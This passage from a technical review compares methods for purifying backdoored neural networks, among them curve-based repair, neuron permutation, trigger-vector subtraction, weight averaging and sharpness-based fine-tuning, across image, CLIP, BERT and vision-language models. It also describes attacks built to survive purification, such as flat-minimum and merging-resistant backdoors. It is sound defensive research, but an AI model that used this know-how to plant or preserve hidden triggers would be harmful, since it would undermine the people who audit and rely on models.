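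### A test with an unpoisoned twin

None of these measurements includes an unpoisoned counterpart to the backdoored network, one that shares its early training but is never trained on triggered examples. All the purified models were derived from the backdoored one, so a flat path between them does not show that any has reached the same basin as a clean network.

The twin has to share more than the initial random weights, because copies separated at the start usually end up with a barrier between them. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 avoided this if they separated after 2,000 steps, or about five epochs. A researcher could train a network on clean data up to such a point, then copy it and poison only one copy's data. Zhang and colleagues' networks learned their backdoors within about ten epochs, so there should be enough training left for the attack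 to succeed. A third copy, trained on clean data in another order, would show how large a barrier to expect without poison.

The researcher would then purify the backdoored copy and measure clean loss and backdoor loss on three paths: from the backdoored model to the twin, from the backdoored model to the purified one, and from the purified model to the twin. If clean loss is flat on all three, the models share a basin and the backdoor occupies only part of it. This would favour Wei and colleagues' account, in which training can leave the backdoor region without crossing a barrier. If there are barriers on both paths to the twin but none between the backdoored and purified models, then poisoning led to a different basin and purification did not leave it. If purification moves the model from one basin to another, as the two-basin claim holds, there should be a barrier between the backdoored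 and purified models and none between the purified model and the twin. Min and colleagues' clean-error results already count against the first of these predictions.

Backdoor loss is more useful here than backdoor error because loss has no upper limit, so a hump would be visible even near the purified end of the path. Measuring how far the attacker's label leads the other labels would be better still.

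The test also needs a control for direction, which Wei and colleagues' experiment lacked. Kiss and colleagues' work on clean networks offers a model. They moved a wide ResNet-20 in a random direction by its distance to another trained network, and its accuracy hardly changed. When they moved it up to five times as far, accuracy stayed nearly constant at first and then dropped sharply. The same control for a backdoored network would move it in a random direction by its distance to the purified version. If ASR stays high after this move, the direction of purification matters and distance alone cannot explain the removal.

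## Repair by curved paths, neuron permutation and weight arithmetic

Some repair methods construct a new model from the weights of existing ones. They choose a point on a curve between two backdoored models, subtract an estimate of the backdoor from a backdoored model's weights, or average the weights of several models. Each method relies on an assumption about where clean solutions lie in weight space, so its successes and failures are evidence about that geometry.

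### A curve between two backdoored models

Mode connectivity repair comes from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues. It needs a small set of clean examples and two backdoored models of the same design. It joins their weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth arc whose bend depends on a third set of weights, θ_c:

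φ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ_c + t² · θ₂

As with the movable corner that Garipov and colleagues used, training adjusts only θ_c. It minimises the average clean loss along the curve:

mean of L_D(φ(t)) over t drawn evenly from 0 to 1

This objective does not refer to the trigger. If low clean loss near backdoored models always came with low backdoor loss, every point on the curve would keep the backdoor.

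Zhao and colleagues trained two VGG networks on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 data, with a patch trigger on 10% of the images, and two ResNets on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10, most models on the curve between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the trigger. Clean accuracy is usually lowest near the middle of such curves, and the reported models are from near one end, at t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 for SVHN. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

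| Clean examples | CIFAR-10, curve | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | SVHN, curve | SVHN, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 / 1.1 | 84 / 1.5 | 96 / 2.5 | 96 / 14 |
| 250 | 77 / 3.3 | 74 / 1.9 | 89 / 4.3 | 89 / 63 |
| 50 | 63 / 2.5 | 46 / 2.8 | 82 / 16 | 76 / 60 |

On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor as well as the curve did, but the curve gave higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, the curve removed the backdoor much better than fine-tuning did.

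At t = 0.1, the formula gives a weight of 0.81 to the first backdoored model, 0.18 to θ_c and 0.01 to the second backdoored model. The purified model is therefore roughly the first model moved 18% of the way towards θ_c. The second model affects the result mainly by influencing where training puts θ_c.

Zhao and colleagues also moved the backdoored weights in random directions. On CIFAR-10, this random noise cut clean accuracy to between 21% and 24% and left ASR above 90%. This suggests that direction matters, but the comparison is weak because the noisy networks may have been close to giving every image the attacker's label, which would produce 10% accuracy and 100% ASR.

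A defender usually has only one backdoored model. The proposed solution is to fine-tune a copy of it on clean data and use that copy as the other end of the curve.

### When both ends share a basin

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested mode connectivity repair against a much wider range of attacks. The main results cover 32 combinations of attack and poison ratio on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A repair counted as successful if ASR ended below 15%. Mode connectivity repair succeeded in only two cases, and in one of those the attack had never worked. Against the Blended attack with 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it left ASR at 99%.

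They attribute the failures to the choice of endpoints. A slightly fine-tuned copy lies in the same basin as the original, and they show that for the SSBA attack, the backdoor loss stays low along the whole curve between the two. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues measured along straight paths. But the original experiments also used different attacks, with patch triggers, which plain fine-tuning often removes too. Joining two separately trained networks with a Blended backdoor would show whether the endpoints or the attack matters more.

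### Reordering neurons

A defender who has only one model can still obtain a second endpoint of the curved path, in a different basin, by reordering the network's neurons, which changes its weights but not its outputs.

For example, a network might have two ReLU neurons and an output that is positive for the correct label and negative for the attacker's. The first neuron detects an ordinary feature, x₁, and has an outgoing weight of 1. The second detects the trigger feature, x₂, and has an outgoing weight of −1. Each neuron's other incoming weights are zero. A clean input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the trigger changes x₂ to 2.

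| Network | Output for clean input | Output for triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 |
| Neurons swapped | 1 | −1 |
| Halfway between the two | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway, after clean training of the outgoing weights | 1 | 3 |

Halfway between the original and the swapped copy, both neurons respond equally to both features and both outgoing weights are zero, so the network has lost both its ordinary behaviour and its backdoor. Clean training then raises each outgoing weight to 1, which restores the correct output for the clean input. This training includes no triggered examples that could restore the backdoor, and in this case the trigger now increases the score for the correct label.

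A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and the backdoor is equally effective in each. Weights with a working backdoor therefore cannot all lie in one ball around the backdoored model. The backdoor region that Wei and colleagues describe is at most one of a vast number of copies.

### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues built a removal method on this symmetry, called Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). It works in rounds, using clean data throughout:

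1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that each layer's activity differs as much as possible from the original's.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the original and the copy, and take the model at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original's as closely as possible.
4. Train a second curve, from the original to the realigned model, and again take the model at t = 0.4.
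5. Fine-tune the result slightly and use it as the starting model for the next round.

Step 1 searches for the neuron permutation P that maximises the sum of ‖xᵢ − P·xᵢ‖² over all clean images, where xᵢ is the vector of a layer's activations on image i. Step 3 minimises the corresponding distance between the two models.

The first curve passes through models with high backdoor loss, but their clean loss is also too high for practical use. Realignment brings the chosen model back to the original's basin, where the second curve can reach a lower clean loss. One round did not remove the backdoor, so the researchers used three. More rounds, or a value of t closer to 0.5, removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy further.

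The first curve also avoids a problem with the barriers that Min and colleagues measured between backdoored and purified models. Its two ends compute the same function, so they have the same backdoor loss. The two barrier formulas therefore agree, and the loss along the curve does rise above its value at the ends. But this rise separates two copies of the same backdoored network, so it is not evidence that clean and backdoored models occupy different basins.

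TSC brought ASR below 15% in all 32 cases. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.9% to 78.7% on ImageNet-100. The method needs no labels if the original training used none, so Peng and colleagues also applied it to SimCLR and CLIP image encoders, which turn pictures into features for other tasks. SimCLR trains an encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, and CLIP trains one to match pictures with their captions. They used two rounds and t = 0.25 for both. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent.

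| Backdoored model | No defence | Mode connectivity repair | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, BadNets, 5% poison | 92.6 / 88.7 | 92.2 / 7.6 | 89.2 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, Blended, 5% poison | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.2 / 99.0 | 90.1 / 10.5 |
| ImageNet-100 classifier, Blended, 1% poison | 84.9 / 98.0 | 85.0 / 97.6 | 75.9 / 6.4 |
| SimCLR (ImageNet), tested on house numbers | 72.6 / 99.2 | 71.3 / 34.2 | 66.4 / 3.6 |
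| CLIP, tested on food photographs without further training | 67.7 / 100.0 | 66.5 / 99.6 | 61.7 / 0.3 |

Mode connectivity repair worked on encoders in some cases, cutting the attack success rate of the SimCLR models to below 8% when the task was to classify traffic signs or everyday objects.

The mathematical argument for TSC is weaker than these results. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the average loss along a curve and shows that misaligning the curve's endpoints raises the bound. A higher bound allows a higher backdoor loss but does not guarantee one.

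The success of TSC can also be explained without basins. As in the two-neuron example, mixing misaligned networks damages everything they have learned, and clean training then rebuilds only the ordinary behaviour. The relabelling method from *Selective Amnesia* works similarly but uses wrong labels to do the damage. A useful control would be to damage the backdoored network equally by other means, such as random noise, and then train it on clean data for the same length of time. Matching the training time matters because each TSC curve takes 200 epochs to train.

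### Subtracting a trigger vector

TSC uses no information about where the backdoor is. Task arithmetic tries to locate it. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. Adding the vector to a model can give it the corresponding skill, and subtracting the vector can remove the skill. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treat a backdoor as one such skill. They fine-tune the backdoored model, with weights θ_b, on triggered examples that carry the attacker's label. This strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights θ_b+t. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

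trigger vector: τ = θ_b+t − θ_b

purified model: θ_b − α · τ

Here α is the strength of the subtraction and is chosen by testing a range of values. If the fine-tuning consisted of a single gradient step with learning rate r, τ would be −r · ∇L_p, and subtracting it would be a step of gradient ascent on the backdoor loss. With more steps, τ combines many gradients into one fixed direction. Repeated gradient ascent on the backdoor loss worked about as well as subtracting τ for one or two epochs, but then often ruined clean accuracy.

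In their first experiments, they fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on three datasets, each with 3% of the images poisoned, and estimated each trigger vector from 2,000 triggered examples. Subtracting the vector lowered ASR from above 91% to 2% or less for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and kept about 96% of the clean accuracy. For example, on CIFAR-100 with BadNets, ASR fell from 100% to 0.02% and accuracy from 88.8% to 85.6%.

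A trigger vector from one model also reduced attack success in others. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from backdoored ImageNet models and subtracted them from models fine-tuned on SUN397, a scene dataset, where the same trigger pointed to a different label. ASR fell from 91% to 1% for BadNets and from 99.9% to 5% for Blended, though clean accuracy also fell by 12 points for Blended. The vector seems to represent the network's response to the trigger more than the particular label. All these models started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons were presumably in the same order. The same subtraction would probably fail between separately trained networks.

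The next experiments poisoned all of CLIP using 500,000 captioned images. On the larger version of the model, a trigger vector computed from 1,500 triggered examples cut the ASR of BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model, from 100.0% to 0.1%. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples, left the ASR at 74%.

This comparison favours the method that is given the trigger. A defender with triggered pictures could also use exact purification. Abdelraheem and colleagues replaced the real trigger with patterns found by DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that makes different pictures produce similar features. Vectors based on these patterns brought ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on the smaller CLIP model, but BadNets kept an ASR of 15% on the larger one. DECREE cannot detect BadCLIP, so the method had no pattern to use against it.

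*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) defines the vector differently, as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task from the same pretrained weights. Adding more of this vector to the clean model moves it in a straight line towards the backdoored one. Along this line, clean accuracy stayed stable while ASR rose sharply. This result is close to one of the three measurements in the test with an unpoisoned twin, and it suggests that both models share a basin for the clean task and that the backdoor is active in only part of it. However, the experiment used CLIP encoders that shared extensive pretraining, so small networks trained from random weights may behave differently.

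Subtracting a backdoor vector made with one trigger apparently works poorly against a backdoor that uses another. Pawlak and colleagues then tried subtracting a generic vector, made with a white square, from models with an unknown backdoor. The attack was BadMerging, which is designed to survive merging one backdoored model with several clean ones. On ImageNet-100, ASR fell only from 84% to 67%. In a harder test with six different tasks, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Parameters to Feature Space* that generic subtraction reduced ASR from 98% to 64% but also cut average accuracy from 64% to 43%.

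### Averaging with other models

Averaging a backdoored model with others requires no estimate of the backdoor. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, take n models of the same design and with the same task, one of them with the backdoor in question, and average their weights:

θ_avg = (θ_b + θ₁ + … + θ_n−1) / n

Averaging the weights of n models equally, when one is backdoored, gives a point on the straight path from the backdoored model to the average of the others, at t = 1 − 1/n. With one other model, t = 0.5, and with five, t ≈ 0.83.

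They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with five backdoors. One, a version of BadNets, inserted rare words, another inserted a whole sentence, and a third replaced words with synonyms. The table gives ASR in percent. The last column shows how often a model without a backdoor produced the attacker's label on the same inputs, which is the lowest rate a repair can reasonably aim for.

| Backdoor | No defence | Average with one clean model | Average of all five backdoored models and a clean one | Clean model |
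|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. Even averaging the five backdoored models without a clean one reduced the ASR of the rare words to 17.3%. Averaging would have preserved a direction in weight space that all five backdoors shared, so each backdoor must have depended mostly on changes that the other models lacked.

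Averaging worked less well when the backdoored model had moved further from its pretrained weights than its partner. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean model trained for three, ASR was still 67%. Averaging with one clean model trained on a different set of film reviews barely affected the rare-word backdoor, whose ASR remained at 99.5%. Adding models trained on restaurant and product reviews reduced it to 13%. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly steep fall, from 91.7% with two models to 16.7% with four and zero with seven.

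In the two-weight model, averaging with n − 1 clean models shrinks the trigger weight to 1/n of its original value. The ordinary weight stays the same because every model shares it. ASR would stay high until the trigger weight became too small to override the correct label, which fits the steep falls.

Averaging cannot remove a weakness that all the models share. BadMerging optimises its trigger to exploit existing weaknesses in the pretrained model. When one model in ten was backdoored, Pawlak and colleagues found an ASR of 84% for BadMerging and 0.3% for BadNets on ImageNet-100. The BadMerging trigger still worked on averages of only clean models, so part of this vulnerability was already in the weights before the attacker's fine-tuning.

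Zhu, Hu and colleagues get better results by training the partner model specifically for the repair. They search for input changes that activate backdoor-like features, train a model from the pretrained weights to resist these changes, and mix it with the backdoored merged model. Training also accounts for intermediate points on the path between the two models, so that the backdoor fades early. In the six-task test, this reduced BadMerging's ASR to 0.5%, with an average accuracy of 59%.

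### One direction or a whole region?

The success of trigger vectors suggests that a backdoor occupies a single direction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, using models that answer questions about pictures, mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attacker had fine-tuned only the adapter, a small network that passes image features to the language model. They split each layer's weight update, ΔW, into its main directions and compared the top five with those of a clean update. For all six attacks, most directions were within 30° of the clean ones, but one was more than 70° away.

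These are directions among a layer's inputs. If the columns of a matrix D are the unusual directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the repair is

W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

For inputs along D, the layer then responds as it did before the attacker's fine-tuning. This brought ASR to about zero. But ASR was also low when Yang and colleagues kept only the unusual directions of the update. These directions were necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient, because the backdoor also relied on changes that served the ordinary task. This counts against a strict reading of the hypothesis of Abdelraheem and colleagues, in which one direction in weight space alone controls the backdoor.

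The same experiments help explain why clean fine-tuning often fails. It moved the weights, but hardly at all along the unusual directions. Yang and colleagues measured the squared size of the update along these directions before and after each defence. Clean fine-tuning and the other existing defences they tested left at least 93% of it, whereas their projection left at most 17%. A defender needs the pretrained weights to find these directions, but not a finished clean model, because fine-tuning the pretrained adapter on clean data for two steps identified them almost exactly.

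The weights with a working backdoor can therefore fill a large region even when a small change in the right direction would remove the backdoor. In the two-weight model, where only w₂ controls the trigger's contribution, these weights form a long, narrow strip. Subtracting a trigger vector moves the weights straight across the strip's width, while TSC takes a longer route out and loses more accuracy.

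It is less clear whether the same weight change can remove different backdoors. The averaging results suggest that it mostly cannot, but *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a Llama model to ignore one trigger also weakened its other backdoors. This effect grew with the share of training examples that contained the trigger.

The direction may also serve other purposes. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, estimated a backdoor direction in language models from the difference between average internal activity on triggered and ordinary prompts. They then edited the weights so that the layers could no longer produce activity in that direction. This largely removed the backdoor, but it also made a version of Qwen3 with a BadNets backdoor more likely to comply with harmful requests. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions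 the model uses to refuse such requests, so Kim and colleagues had to preserve four refusal directions to avoid this side effect. Their method works only if the defender already knows the trigger.

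## Measurements of how sharply the loss curves

Karim and colleagues' sharpness explanation concerns the curvature of the clean loss. Researchers can measure this curvature without knowing the trigger, because the calculation uses only clean data.

### Sharp and flat minima

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is ½ · a · w². The minimum is at w = 0, and the curvature there is the second derivative, a. If a is 500, moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 2.5. If a is 5, the same change raises it by 0.025. The first minimum is sharp and the second is flat, although the loss is zero at both.

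The loss can curve differently in each direction in weight space. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers usually report the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of all the eigenvalues.

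These numbers depend on which loss is measured, so the same weights can be at a sharp minimum of the clean loss and a flat minimum of the backdoor loss. In the two-weight model, the Hessian of the clean loss has m₁ and m₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Neither m₁ nor m₂ depends on the weights, so the clean loss is equally sharp at the backdoored model and the honest one. Any link between sharpness and backdoors must therefore come from features of real networks that this model lacks.

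### Two conjectures

Karim and colleagues state the explanation as two conjectures:

1. A backdoored network has to learn two distributions of data, clean and poisoned, so it reaches a sharper minimum of the clean loss than a network without a backdoor.
2. Proper fine-tuning on clean data can bring the network to a smoother minimum, which removes the backdoor and keeps clean accuracy high.

They reason that a trigger changes the picture only slightly but has to change the prediction completely, so the network must respond steeply. This argument is about triggered pictures and does not explain why the loss on clean pictures should also be steep. The second conjecture is also hard to refute, because "proper" means fine-tuning that reaches an optimum for the clean data, and a failed attempt might not count as proper.

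Their evidence comes from PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. They fine-tuned different parts of each network for 100 epochs on a clean set about 1% the size of the training set, using either ordinary gradient descent or their own method, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF). A network without a backdoor had a λ_max of 20.1.

| Model | BadNets: λ_max | BadNets: trace | BadNets: ASR | Blended: λ_max | Blended: trace | Blended: ASR |
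|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 573.8 | 6,626 | 100% | 715.5 | 7,598 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, last layer | 556.1 | 6,726 | 98.3% | 541.7 | 5,873 | 97.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all layers | 4.4 | 25 | 4.9% | 4.7 | 28 | 4.8% |
| NGF, last layer | 2.8 | 17 | 1.9% | 2.4 | 16 | 0.4% |

In a quadratic approximation, moving the weights of the backdoored BadNets model by 0.1 in the sharpest direction would raise the clean loss by about 2.9, more than the loss of 2.3 from random guessing among ten classes. After NGF, the same movement would raise it by about 0.014. Two other attacks showed the same pattern.

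The models fall into two groups, sharp ones with a working backdoor and flat ones without. This fits both conjectures, but it does not show whether one change caused the other, or which did, or whether a third factor caused both. The purified models are also several times flatter than the network that never had a backdoor, so fine-tuning did more than restore normal curvature. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers of the BadNets model lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 85.9%, which suggests that it changed the network substantially. A large shift in the weights could have produced both the flatness and the low ASR.

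A high λ_max shows that the loss is sharp in at least one direction, but not that the backdoor depends on that direction. In the BadNets model, the Hessian's trace is only about twelve times λ_max, although the network has about 11 million weights. The average curvature is therefore about 0.0006, and the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

### Why the natural gradient helps

Ordinary gradient descent takes long steps where the loss is steep and short steps where it is nearly flat. NGF corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix, F, an approximation to the Hessian that needs only first derivatives. For each clean example, it takes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, multiplies every pair of entries in that gradient, and averages the resulting tables over the examples. Each update is then

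θ ← θ − r · F⁻¹ · ∇L(θ)

where r is the learning rate. Inverting F is practical because the method trains only the last layer. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean data, and this raises accuracy by roughly a point. Over 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, NGF lowered ASR by an average of 95.0 percentage points and accuracy by 3.3. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers did almost as well on ASR, with a drop of 92.6 points, but cost 6.0 points of accuracy.

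When the earlier layers are frozen, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so it has no bad local minima. This contradicts Karim and colleagues' explanation that ordinary gradient descent on the last layer fails because it gets trapped in one. Slow progress is a more likely reason. When they extended ordinary training of the last layer from 100 epochs to 2,500, the ASR fell to 7% for Blended but remained at 82% for BadNets.

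The two-weight model shows how NGF could speed this up. The gradient for the trigger weight is m₂ · w₂, and dividing by the curvature, m₂, leaves w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step then multiplies the trigger weight by 0.9 for any nonzero m₂. Halving the weight takes about 7 steps, compared with 693 for ordinary gradient descent when m₂ is 0.01. The backdoor fades because NGF moves faster along a flat direction, while the curvature of the loss stays the same. NGF's success is therefore weak evidence for the second conjecture.

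### Penalising sharpness directly

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, include sharpness in the training objective, which makes for a better test. Their method, FIP, minimises

L_D(θ) + η₁ · Tr(F) + ½ · η₂ · Σ F̄ᵢ · (θᵢ − θ_bd,i)²

The constants η₁ and η₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalises the trace of F, a proxy for the trace of the Hessian, which is an upper limit on λ_max. The second penalises moving each weight away from its backdoored value, in proportion to the weight's importance for clean data, F̄ᵢ. To save time, the standard version splits each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions and adjusts only the strength of each direction. In one example, this reduces a layer's trainable parameters from 819,200 to 256.

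FIP lowered ASR by an average of 95.9 points over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by 2.3 points. It also worked on video, three-dimensional shapes and machine translation. Most of the drop in ASR came from fine-tuning on clean data, and the trace penalty, which explicitly favours a flatter loss, added little. In an ablation test on eight attacks, average ASR was 99.7% before purification, 4.6% after purification without the trace penalty, and 1.5% after the full method.

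Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the first conjecture. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a gradient can change as the weights move. The theorem states that the constant for the clean loss, L_c, is smaller than the constant for the poisoned loss, L_b, and that L_b limits the curvature of the overall loss. A higher limit allows a sharper minimum but does not force one. The limit is also loose. If L_c is 10, L_b is 100 and a tenth of the data is poisoned, the curvature of the average loss cannot exceed 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 100 = 19, well below the theorem's limit of 100. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

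The 2024 measurements do not independently confirm the earlier ones. For the four attacks that appear in both papers, the λ_max, trace and ASR values for FIP are identical to the 2023 values for NGF, a different method. The 2024 figures for ANP, the pruning method, are also hard to rely on. All sixteen (λ_max, trace, ASR and accuracy for four attacks) have the same digits after the decimal point as the 2023 figures for ordinary fine-tuning of all layers. For BadNets, for example, λ_max is 8.42 in one and 4.42 in the other. The match is very unlikely to be chance, so the table may contain an error.

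### Other measurements disagree

*BackdoorBench* (2024) reports curvature, computed from 1,024 images, for the same network design, dataset and poison ratio. Most of its backdoored models were at relatively flat points of the clean loss. WaNet was an exception, with a λ_max of 176, which is still less than a third of the values Karim and colleagues found for BadNets and Blended.

The backdoor loss curved sharply for some attacks but not for others. It was flatter than the clean loss for LF, SIG and a Trojan attack, which all use one trigger for every picture. It could be very sharp for Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers vary from picture to picture, and it was also very sharp for BadNets.

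Removing the backdoor did not reliably flatten the loss either. *BackdoorBench* applied four defences to models attacked with BadNets and Blended and found that the losses generally became sharper, especially after ANP and a defence called ABL. The clean loss stayed flat after neural attention distillation and after Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains on the result. The ANP result conflicts with the 2024 paper on FIP, in which ANP reduced λ_max from above 500 to about 10. *BackdoorBench* adds that the Hessian of the backdoor loss is meaningless for a purified model, because the weights are no longer near a minimum of that loss.

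### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor on 5% of the clean training data, and ASR fell only from 98% to 82%. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they then computed the weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and how much adding the trigger changed its activity. The neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest norms, and fine-tuning had hardly changed these norms. As in the forgetting account, fine-tuning had little to correct, so the gradients were small for all neurons and no larger for those related to the backdoor.

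*BackdoorBench* gives an example of the same effect. Fine-tuning changed the neurons' activity and weakened the backdoor much more in a network with 10% poisoning than in one with 5%. The network with 10% poisoning had more to learn because it was only 92% accurate on the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning, compared with 99% for the other.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) produces larger gradients even when the network already fits the data. For each batch, it takes two steps:

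1. Find a small change to the weights, ε, that raises the clean loss as much as possible.
2. Compute the gradient at θ + ε, and use it to update the original weights θ.

In the one-weight example, the ordinary gradient is zero at the minimum. If SAM computes the gradient 0.05 away, it is 25 in the sharp minimum and 0.25 in the flat one. SAM therefore keeps moving the weights in a sharp minimum but has much less effect in a flat one. FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues' extension of SAM, also allows larger changes to larger weights, so it most strongly affects the neurons they suspect of involvement in the backdoor.

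FT-SAM reduced weight norms overall, with the largest reductions in the neurons with the largest norms. On CIFAR-10, average ASR over ten attack settings was 95.7% before any defence, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Accuracy was about 92% after either method. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM cut average ASR from 89.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

Smaller norms may not be essential, since D3 also removes these backdoors while keeping the overall norm of the last layer's weights fixed. FT-SAM probably also moves the weights further than plain fine-tuning, so its success fits both the distance and sharpness explanations.

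The results for plain fine-tuning raise a further problem for the sharpness measurements. Zhu and colleagues and Karim and colleagues both fine-tuned the same network design on about 1% of the training data, with a learning rate of 0.01, for 100 epochs. Against the Blended attack, Zhu and colleagues reported an ASR of 88% and a clean accuracy of 92.1%, while Karim and colleagues reported 4.8% and 87.6%. Some other setting must have differed, and the lower accuracy suggests that Karim and colleagues' network changed much more. Its low curvature may result from this unusually disruptive training.

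### Backdoors in flat minima

If backdoors are removable because they are in sharp minima, an attacker could protect a backdoor by putting it in a flat minimum. Wei and colleagues tested this by training backdoored networks with three strengths of a method that favours flat minima. The table gives ASR in percent. The rows for ordinary training come from their main experiments, which used separately trained networks.

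| Backdoor | Pressure towards flatness | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 95.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| BadNets | Low | 96.4 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 0.8 |
| BadNets | Medium | 96.3 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 0.7 |
| BadNets | High | 95.6 | 71.2 | 54.8 | 1.2 |
| Blended | None | 99.9 | 96.1 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Blended | Low | 99.7 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Blended | Medium | 99.4 | 83.4 | 82.8 | 1.2 |
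| Blended | High | 99.8 | 82.2 | 91.9 | 2.7 |
| WaNet | None | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | Low | 91.5 | 15.9 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| WaNet | Medium | 90.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| WaNet | High | 96.1 | 21.4 | 18.9 | 1.5 |

FT-SAM became less effective against all three backdoors as the pressure towards flatness increased. Plain fine-tuning became much less effective only against BadNets. It became slightly less effective against WaNet, and it removed the flattened Blended backdoors more easily than the ordinary one. D3, which maximises distance, worked in every case.

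If the training did flatten the loss, these results are evidence that a backdoor doesn't need a sharp minimum. The networks had an ASR above 90% at a flat minimum, so reaching one cannot be enough to remove a backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also supports this, reporting that backdoors written directly into a network's weights, without poisoned data, gave smaller Hessian values than backdoors trained in the usual way.

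Karim and colleagues ran a similar test with FIP and interpreted the result differently. When the attacker added the trace penalty to BadNets training, the backdoor's initial ASR fell from 100% to 76% at the strongest setting. Purification also became slightly less effective, leaving an ASR of 7.0% instead of 1.9%. They take the drop in initial ASR as a sign that a smooth model is harder to backdoor, but a backdoor with a 76% success rate still works.

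Sharpness still seems to matter for some defences. FT-SAM worked well on ordinary backdoors and poorly on flattened ones, as one would expect if it depends on the steep loss around a sharp minimum. Some ordinary attacks would then produce sharpness that a defence can exploit, though an attacker can remove it.

Curvature also affects how far the weights have to move. Suppose the backdoor loss must rise by 2. By the Taylor argument, this takes a displacement of 0.1 if the curvature of that loss in the direction of movement is 400, and a displacement of 1 if it is 4. Reducing the curvature a hundredfold therefore puts the edge of the backdoor region ten times as far away. This would explain why D3 succeeded where FT-SAM failed. The argument depends on the curvature of the backdoor loss in the direction of fine-tuning, whereas Karim and colleagues measured the curvature of the clean loss in its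 sharpest direction.

Wei and colleagues controlled how strongly training favoured flatness and reported the effect on ASR. A fuller test would also measure λ_max before and after each defence, and how far the weights moved. If two purified models had moved equally far but differed in curvature, a difference in their ASR would be better evidence for the sharpness explanation than any of these experiments provides.

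### Rescaling the weights

Another objection to all these measurements is that rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights changes a network's measured sharpness, just as it changes distances and straight paths. Suppose a network has one neuron, with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂, and should output 1 for an input of 1. The loss is then ½ · (w₁w₂ − 1)². λ_max is 2 when both weights are 1, but about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1.

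Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, point out that someone could use rescaling to make a sharp minimum look flat. The usual remedy is to measure each change in proportion to the size of the weight:

highest value of L(θ + ε) − L(θ), where the sum of (εᵢ/θᵢ)² is at most ρ²

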